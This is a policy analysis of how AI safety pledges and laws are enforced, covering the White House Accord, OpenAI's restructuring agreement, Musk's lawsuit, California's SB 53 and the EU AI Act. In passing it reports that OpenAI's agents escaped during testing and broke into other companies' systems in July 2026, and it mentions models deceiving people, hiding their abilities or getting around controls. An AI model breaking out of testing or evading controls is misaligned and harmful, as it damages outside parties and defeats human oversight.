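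xAI's framework shows how a precise promise can disappear before it binds anyone. A draft contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack skills, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, had no such limits. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, although it had committed itself to sharing its test results.

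### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul pledge involved Google, which had kept the promise to publish a framework. In Seoul, Google had also promised to be open about how it was carrying out its commitments and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models' risks. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that full documentation would come when the model became generally available.

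In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the pledge. They wanted Google to set clear deadlines for publishing its safety evaluations. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. It did not admit a breach and was not penalised.

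Google had a case, because the Seoul text set no date for publishing test results and did not say whether an experimental release counted. But its reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the promise, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The pledge gave no court, regulator or anyone else the authority to decide which reading was correct.

The parliamentarians had a legitimate claim and some ability to embarrass Google. To force it to publish, they would have had to pass a law, and 60 members are far short of a majority in either House. Their letter also came four months after the model card, too late to correct anything for that model, so the most they could hope for was better behaviour next time. If Google did behave better, it would be hard to credit the letter, because EU rules on documenting such models began to apply in the same month.

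### The White House Accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign the accord.

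The Accord is two pages long and is mostly about who checks the companies' safety work. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop it from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
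3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who use AI for harm. He did not mention the FTC, which polices deceptive claims.

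Earlier that month Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In Mitchell and colleagues' terms, the White House had power and legitimacy, but there was reason to doubt that it thought the matter urgent.

On 3 December, however, the White House published dates for the commitments, which its AI task force had agreed with the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The dates are as voluntary as the Accord itself, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor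 model safety’*.

Even so, these promises are easier to check than those of 2023. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will look bad. The 2023 pledge set no comparable dates, so a company that had done nothing could always say it was still working on it.

A board committee that hears directly from an outside auditor also depends less on the chief executive for safety information than OpenAI's directors did in 2023. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and the public may never see the findings. If the committee learns of a serious problem and does nothing, the Accord gives nobody outside the company a right to demand a correction.

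### Who audits the auditors

Much therefore depends on how good the auditors are, but the Accord does not say who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not define independence or address conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that helped design the controls being audited, or exclude its most serious risks from the audit and then advertise the favourable report.

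Desai wants auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and submit to independent review. She runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms. Her argument still holds up, because a company chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but that profession has had decades to develop rules on competence and independence.

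Desai thinks the job needs two kinds of expertise, and that neither group of experts is qualified to assess everything. Accountants and security assessors know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures, but may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. Specialist evaluators such as METR can look for that, but have less experience of auditing a large company's internal controls.

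The timetable makes this harder, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. California has begun to fill the gap with two laws, signed in September 2026, that set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The Accord does not require the companies to use anyone from either list.

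### Whether pledges lead to law or take its place

Wildeford gives the best case for pledges like these in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He wrote it during the Paris summit of February 2025, as several companies were publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. On this view, a pledge is an early stage of regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily, and US regulators later made many of them compulsory. Legislators who write rules for a new technology too early may get them badly wrong, and voluntary practice shows them what works.

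The Seoul pledge arguably helped later lawmakers. The EU and California built legal duties around the safety frameworks that companies had started to publish, and a law requiring a company to follow its own framework would have been harder to write if no company had one.

Pledges can also matter in court without any new law. Judges and juries deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what other companies in its industry do. If most AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities before release, one that skips the tests will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. The Accord could strengthen such cases, because an auditor's warning that a company ignored would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued. For the same reason, a company's lawyers may prefer a very narrow audit.

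Wildeford also sets out the case against relying on pledges. A company can withdraw from one whenever it likes. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google said it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and in early 2025 it removed that commitment, citing competition among its reasons. Competition also puts pressure on companies that intend to keep their pledges, and they cannot easily relieve it by agreeing among themselves. When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to slow the development of their models, four subscribers to AI services sued them, along with Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their coordination broke antitrust law. A statute that applied to every company would avoid most of the antitrust risk.

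A stronger objection is that pledges keep laws from being passed, because they let politicians say the problem is being dealt with. The events of 29 September, the day of the signing, look like an example. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports this, citing Warner's office. A single objection blocks unanimous consent, so the Senate did not vote the bill down. Warner said he would keep pushing it.

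Despite the timing, the Accord probably did not stop the bill, because Congress was already stuck. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in mid-September senators were negotiating a draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled on the morning of 29 September, before the companies signed anything. Nearly two weeks earlier, senators had also blocked another fast-track attempt, when John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

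Trump had opposed federal legislation throughout, which explains both why the Accord is voluntary and much of the difficulty in Congress. The Accord could still make a law less likely by giving senators who don't want one an argument against it. But according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start".

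The companies described the 2023 pledge as a stopgap too, and more than three years later Congress has not replaced it. Pledges have laid the groundwork for laws where legislators already wanted to regulate, as in California and the EU, but have done little to make legislators in Washington want to. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and calls companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in design, but includes them because in practice they are what governs the most capable systems. Aviation had decades to turn its voluntary practices into rules. Wildeford doubts AI will allow that much time, and a serious enough accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

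## OpenAI's restructuring: two attorneys general obtain a binding agreement

Nobody had the right to demand that companies keep their voluntary pledges to governments. But a charity controlled OpenAI, and US states supervise charities. When OpenAI wanted to change its corporate form, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the change in court. In October 2025 they agreed not to do so in return for written commitments from OpenAI, several of them about safety.

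### Why OpenAI needed two states on its side

An attorney general acts on behalf of the people a charity is meant to benefit. OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, therefore in effect represented everyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because state law makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets held in California, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

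Either attorney general could have asked a court to block a restructuring that cheated the charity or abandoned its purpose. Investors would hesitate to put billions of dollars into a company whose shares a judge might later cancel, so in practice OpenAI needed both officials to say they would not object.

OpenAI's first plan, which became public in 2024, would have turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The charity would have given up control in exchange for shares, which would have funded separate work in areas such as science and education. OpenAI said it needed the change to attract investment. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser.

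In March 2025 a federal judge denied Elon Musk's request to block OpenAI's plan, but offered him an early trial in his lawsuit against the company. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. That spring a second coalition, Not For Private Gain, which included former OpenAI employees, told both attorneys general that the plan was illegal.

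On 5 May OpenAI dropped the most contested part of its plan, announcing that the charity would keep control. Ten days later it nevertheless wrote to Bonta, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

The two attorneys general kept negotiating the details. On 5 September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board about deaths linked to ChatGPT, including the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and said the company's safeguards had not worked. OpenAI still needed their cooperation, so it could not dismiss the letter. California signed its agreement on 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object either.

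| | Before the restructuring | First plan, 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control | Full control of the for-profit arm | None | Appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Investors' profits | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Charity's financial interest | Profits above the cap | Shares | About 26% of the company |
| What directors weigh on safety | The charity's mission | A public purpose along with shareholders' interests | The mission only |

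San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* valued the charity's 26% stake at $130 billion. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, became one of the richest in the world.

Delay gave the attorneys general leverage because each month of it hurt OpenAI more than it hurt them. OpenAI's board did not have this advantage in November 2023.

### What the safety committee may stop

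The fullest public text is California's six-page California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's terms are nearly the same.

The most powerful safety body under the agreement is the Safety and Security Committee of the charity's board. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and can require the company to reduce a risk. It can also halt a model's release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The company and the charity must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and send a copy to the attorney general.

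The committee already had much of this authority under a board resolution of September 2024. But the charity must now notify California before making any material change, so the board can no longer take that authority away quietly.

The text mentions halting a release but not halting training or internal tests. That could be a serious gap, since the agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 escaped during testing. The committee's power to require safeguards probably covers tests, but OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle this.

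### What directors must weigh

The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may trade safety against profit, as long as they consider both. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder who lost money because the board held back a dangerous model would therefore have a weak case against the directors.

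But the memorandum does not define what counts as a safety and security issue. If OpenAI had to choose between releasing a model in March and testing it until May, the directors could treat the choice as a safety decision, which the rule covers, or as a commercial decision about timing, which it doesn't.

The mission is also broad. OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured, according to Gioino (2026). In the new statement, the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The change doesn't breach the agreement, which preserves the mission as stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation. But it means a director could sincerely conclude that releasing a useful model sooner serves the mission, even at some risk.

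Much therefore depends on who the directors are. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the charity's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. This gives him some way to check what the chief executive tells him. Nearly all the other directors sit on both boards. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

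The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the charity's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, and put him on the safety committee. California's text refers to "one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which suggests that OpenAI was supposed to take an existing charity director off the company's board. It added a new director instead, so nine of the charity's eleven directors still serve on both boards. The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

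### What the state learns, and what it can do

Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the charity's committees twice a year. The charity must also give 21 days' written notice before consenting to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the special shares through which the charity appoints directors
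- a move of either headquarters out of California

The charity pays for any experts the state hires to review these changes. Three weeks would give the state time to go to court, but the memorandum does not give it a veto. The memorandum also does not specifically require OpenAI to tell the state about a safety incident or a model the committee delayed. State officials would have to ask at a meeting or rely on the general duty to provide timely information about the company's operations.

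If OpenAI breaks the agreement, California can take it to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. In that sense the agreement is binding, unlike the voluntary pledges. But the memorandum sets no penalty. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to comply, which would work well if a required director were missing but would do little about a dangerous model already in use. There may also be a dispute over wording, because the memorandum calls its main terms "Representations", a word lawyers often use for statements of fact. But those terms follow the phrase "It is therefore agreed", so a court would probably treat most of them as promises.

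The attorney general also kept all his existing rights, and his agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information. If OpenAI misled him, he could bring a case under charity law and perhaps try to undo the restructuring. This threat was much stronger before the deal closed. A judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring once investors have bought shares in the new company, because that would hurt many people who did nothing wrong.

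OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, which is unrelated to safety. The introduction emphasizes the thousands of jobs and the tax revenue that OpenAI brings. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the commitment among Bonta's achievements. There is no evidence that he gave up a safety term to get it. But state officials want more than safety from a large employer, and a company can offer jobs in place of safeguards it would rather not provide.

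### What the campaigners gained

The charities and former employees were what Mitchell and colleagues call dependent stakeholders. They could not delay the restructuring themselves, so they took their arguments to the two attorneys general, who had that power.

It is hard to say how much difference the campaigners made. Jennings had opened her review six months before the April petition, so the petitioners did not start it. OpenAI changed its plan within four weeks of the petition, but it was also talking to both attorneys general and facing Musk in court. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The campaigners probably helped most by showing that experienced lawyers thought the plan illegal and that allowing it would be controversial.

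In November 2025, Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to the charity's mission. The restructuring removed the cap on profits, for example.

The campaigners also did not become parties to the agreement, unlike the unions in Bangladesh, so they can't take OpenAI to court over it. They can only monitor the company and complain to officials who can sue. In May 2026, the *OpenAI Report Card* group wrote to Bonta that the overlapping boards lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight.

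In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a check of the 20 main terms. It rated five as met, and eight more as "presumed compliant", mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It suspected breaches of three: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety, the company's duty to give the charity the staff and resources it needs, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

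The coalition opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it acknowledges in its table how little outsiders can see. It found no public evidence that anyone supports the safety committee full-time, and the committee's members are part-time directors. If nobody does, the committee can stop a release but depends heavily on the company to tell it when it should.

The best evidence that the committee has any effect is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. He reported no resistance. When the agreement was announced, a critic named Weissman had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence that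 it has. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or whether the company would have delayed them anyway.

The agreement also requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The first year ended in late October 2026, and no report seems to have appeared by early December. The agreement sets no publication date, so OpenAI could say it is still writing the report. Bonta's office could ask for it. The office also has a larger matter open with the company, an investigation of the July break-ins.

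### What Musk's lawsuit could enforce

Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its founding promises himself. He had given it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued it in federal court, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. By then he owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk's first problem was standing, the legal right to sue, because policing how a charity uses a gift is normally the attorney general's job. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning he gave the money on terms OpenAI had to respect. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, doubted this. She told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting to a for-profit.

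The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, called the question a "toss-up" when she refused to block the restructuring in March 2025, according to Local News Matters. That October, OpenAI (2025) asked her to decide the trust claim without a trial, arguing that no trust existed and that Musk had no standing. She refused in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear, but that Musk claimed to have given his money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that he lost standing by giving through an intermediary. She let claims of breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment go forward, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

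Only the trust and unjust enrichment claims against OpenAI and its co-founders reached the jury. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day.

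The jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that Musk would have a hard time on appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

The time limit makes it harder for donors to enforce a charity's promises, because charities often change gradually. A donor who sued in 2019, while the charity was still in control, would have struggled to show that it had abandoned any promise. The jury thought Musk already knew enough to sue at least three years before OpenAI proposed to end that control in 2024. If donors put specific terms in writing when they give, both the trust and the date of a breach would be easier to prove.

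Musk's ownership of xAI made his motives suspect. OpenAI argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business, but the jury did not need to rule on this (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). His complaint could still have been sound, but a rival may enforce only the promises, and seek only the remedies, that suit its business. Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity, which eased some of the suspicion, but the other two remedies would still have disrupted his competitor.

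A win for Musk might not have made OpenAI's models safer, either. The two terms he relied on concerned openness and corporate form, and open-sourcing a powerful model can make it easier to misuse. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial.

The lawsuit was much more useful as a source of information. Musk could afford years of litigation, which few donors or charities can, and the case put OpenAI's leaders under oath. It revealed Kolter's account of the delayed models and much of what is known about Altman's dismissal in 2023. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, it also drew attention to Altman's personal stakes, worth more than $2 billion, in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to examine his dealings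 before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

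## Laws that bind companies to their own safety policies: California, New York, Illinois and the EU

California and Delaware obtained their agreement with OpenAI only because a charity controlled the company, and the agreement binds no other developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to every large AI developer. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalise it for not following that framework.

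### How SB 53 works

The law covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on large developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, gives a large developer five main duties:

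1. It must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten topics, such as how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in that case, and how it protects unreleased weights.
2. When it releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.
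3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.
4. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
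5. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or about whether it is following its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

If a large developer fails in any of these duties, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers.

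A company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This rules out silent deletions, which were common with corporate climate targets. But for up to 30 days, outsiders could be comparing a company's conduct with a policy it has already replaced.

The law is weaker at detecting breaches. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The quarterly summaries give officials some information, but the public can't request them or the incident reports, although the state must publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. The reporting duty is also narrow. When OpenAI's agents broke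 into another company in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Legislators accepted some of these gaps to get the bill passed. FPF's *California’s SB 53* describes the bill as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists amendments that exempted good-faith statements, made the assessments of internal use confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

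### What a release is worth beside the penalty

A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, so it took in $1 million in less than half an hour.

A more relevant comparison is between the penalty and the company's gain from the breach. Suppose a new model raises a company's revenue by 10% (an invented figure), and the company can release it four weeks early by skipping tests that its framework requires. The early release would bring in about $3.8 million in extra revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, and about $153 million for one with $20 billion. Some of that revenue would go on computing and other costs, but a single $1 million penalty would still not deter the larger company, even if it were certain to pay.

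The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. New Mexico's case against Facebook showed that even a small maximum penalty can add up to billions of dollars over enough violations. A California court might count each day of a breach or each false statement as a separate violation. But most of SB 53's duties concern a handful of documents and model releases, and the state would need more than 150 violations at the maximum rate to cancel out the gain in this example.

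SB 53's penalty clause also provides only for monetary penalties. It does not mention court orders requiring a company to run the tests it skipped or withdraw the model, so an attorney general who wants to force a correction has to look for authority in other laws.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same main elements, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, as agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025, is somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a repeated violation can cost them $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. That office could matter more than the higher penalty, because its staff would watch AI developers full-time, while an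 attorney general also has to deal with every other kind of business.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on AI companies regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

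A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show how it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must follow | Its own safety framework | Its own safety framework | Duties in the Act, which the code of practice explains |
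| Training threshold for the main safety duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. So it has powers to discover and correct a breach, and SB 53 mostly lacks both.

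Its fines are also much larger. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The company that gained $153 million by skipping tests would be deterred if it thought its chance of paying the full fine was more than about 26%.

The Commission does not seem to have fined an AI developer under these powers yet, but four months is a short time for such a case. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. AI companies may reasonably doubt that the Commission will move much faster against them, so the deterrent is weaker than the maximum fine suggests.

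### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best evidence of how SB 53 works in practice comes from two complaints about OpenAI by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies.

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy calls for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

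OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were required only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

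Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, another campaign group, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if they were, OpenAI had written them, and it published its interpretation only on release, so no one could dispute it beforehand. SB 53's good-faith exemption wouldn't settle the matter either, because it covers only statements and not the duty to follow the framework.

A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but they tend to read unclear laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour. It isn't obvious which approach a judge would take to a policy that a company wrote for itself and a statute then made binding.

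### The complaint over GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each kind, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with its own safeguards.

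OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tiers for any of them. On 14 September the Midas Project accused it of at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. It considered the older policy still the foundation, and said the new one only explained how OpenAI's practices matched particular legal requirements.

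This is a weaker defence than the one in February. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so an assessment under it can't substitute for the missing tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of Astra reports that the model was "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. That is useful evidence about loss of control, but it only compares two models, without placing either in a tier.

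OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But when a large developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the new framework, it should therefore have published a summary. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken the framework. OpenAI could still argue that a summary need not state the tier, or that its other tests amounted to the promised assessment under a different name. A court might accept that, even though OpenAI promised in the framework to assign tiers.

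### Whether the state acted

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California does not seem to have brought a case over either complaint since then. The office may not have thought a fine of a few million dollars was worth a long argument over what a company's own policy meant.

On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Midas Project had made a similar allegation under SB 53.

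The older laws offer California much more than SB 53's penalty clause does. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Giving up the profits would remove the gain that makes a small fine worth paying. SB 53 leaves these laws in place, so a company's safety framework may be most useful as evidence in cases brought under them.

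People other than the attorney general can also sue under the unfair competition law, but only if they have lost money or property. That same month, four campaign groups used it to sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups will have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which is difficult when the claim is mostly about a danger to everyone.

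### Whether the law rewards vague policies

Like deception law, a law that enforces a company's own policy gives the company a reason to promise less. If OpenAI promises to assign a risk tier to every model, anyone can see when a tier is missing, but nobody can check a promise to "consider risk holistically". OpenAI could draw that lesson from its own experience that year. In February an unclear passage gave it a defence, and in September a small non-profit could build a case on a clear passage by checking three safety reports.

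The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so the law did not create the problem. Its low penalty also limits the damage, since a company has little reason to rewrite a policy to avoid a $1 million fine. But legislators can't fix SB 53 just by raising the penalty, because a $100 million fine for breaking a self-written promise would give companies a strong reason to delete every promise that someone could check.

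SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to all ten topics, including how it defines its risk thresholds, and a company can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document". The attorney general could argue that a framework that only says "as appropriate" does not describe an approach. He would have to convince a court, though, because SB 53 does not expressly let any official make rules on how detailed a framework must be.

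*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November 2026, defends the approach more broadly. Ziosi shares Wildeford's worry that early rules may be wrong, and treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Under the law, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government can check their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. On this view, the state should press for detailed frameworks whether or not it plans to sue anyone, because vague ones provide little evidence.

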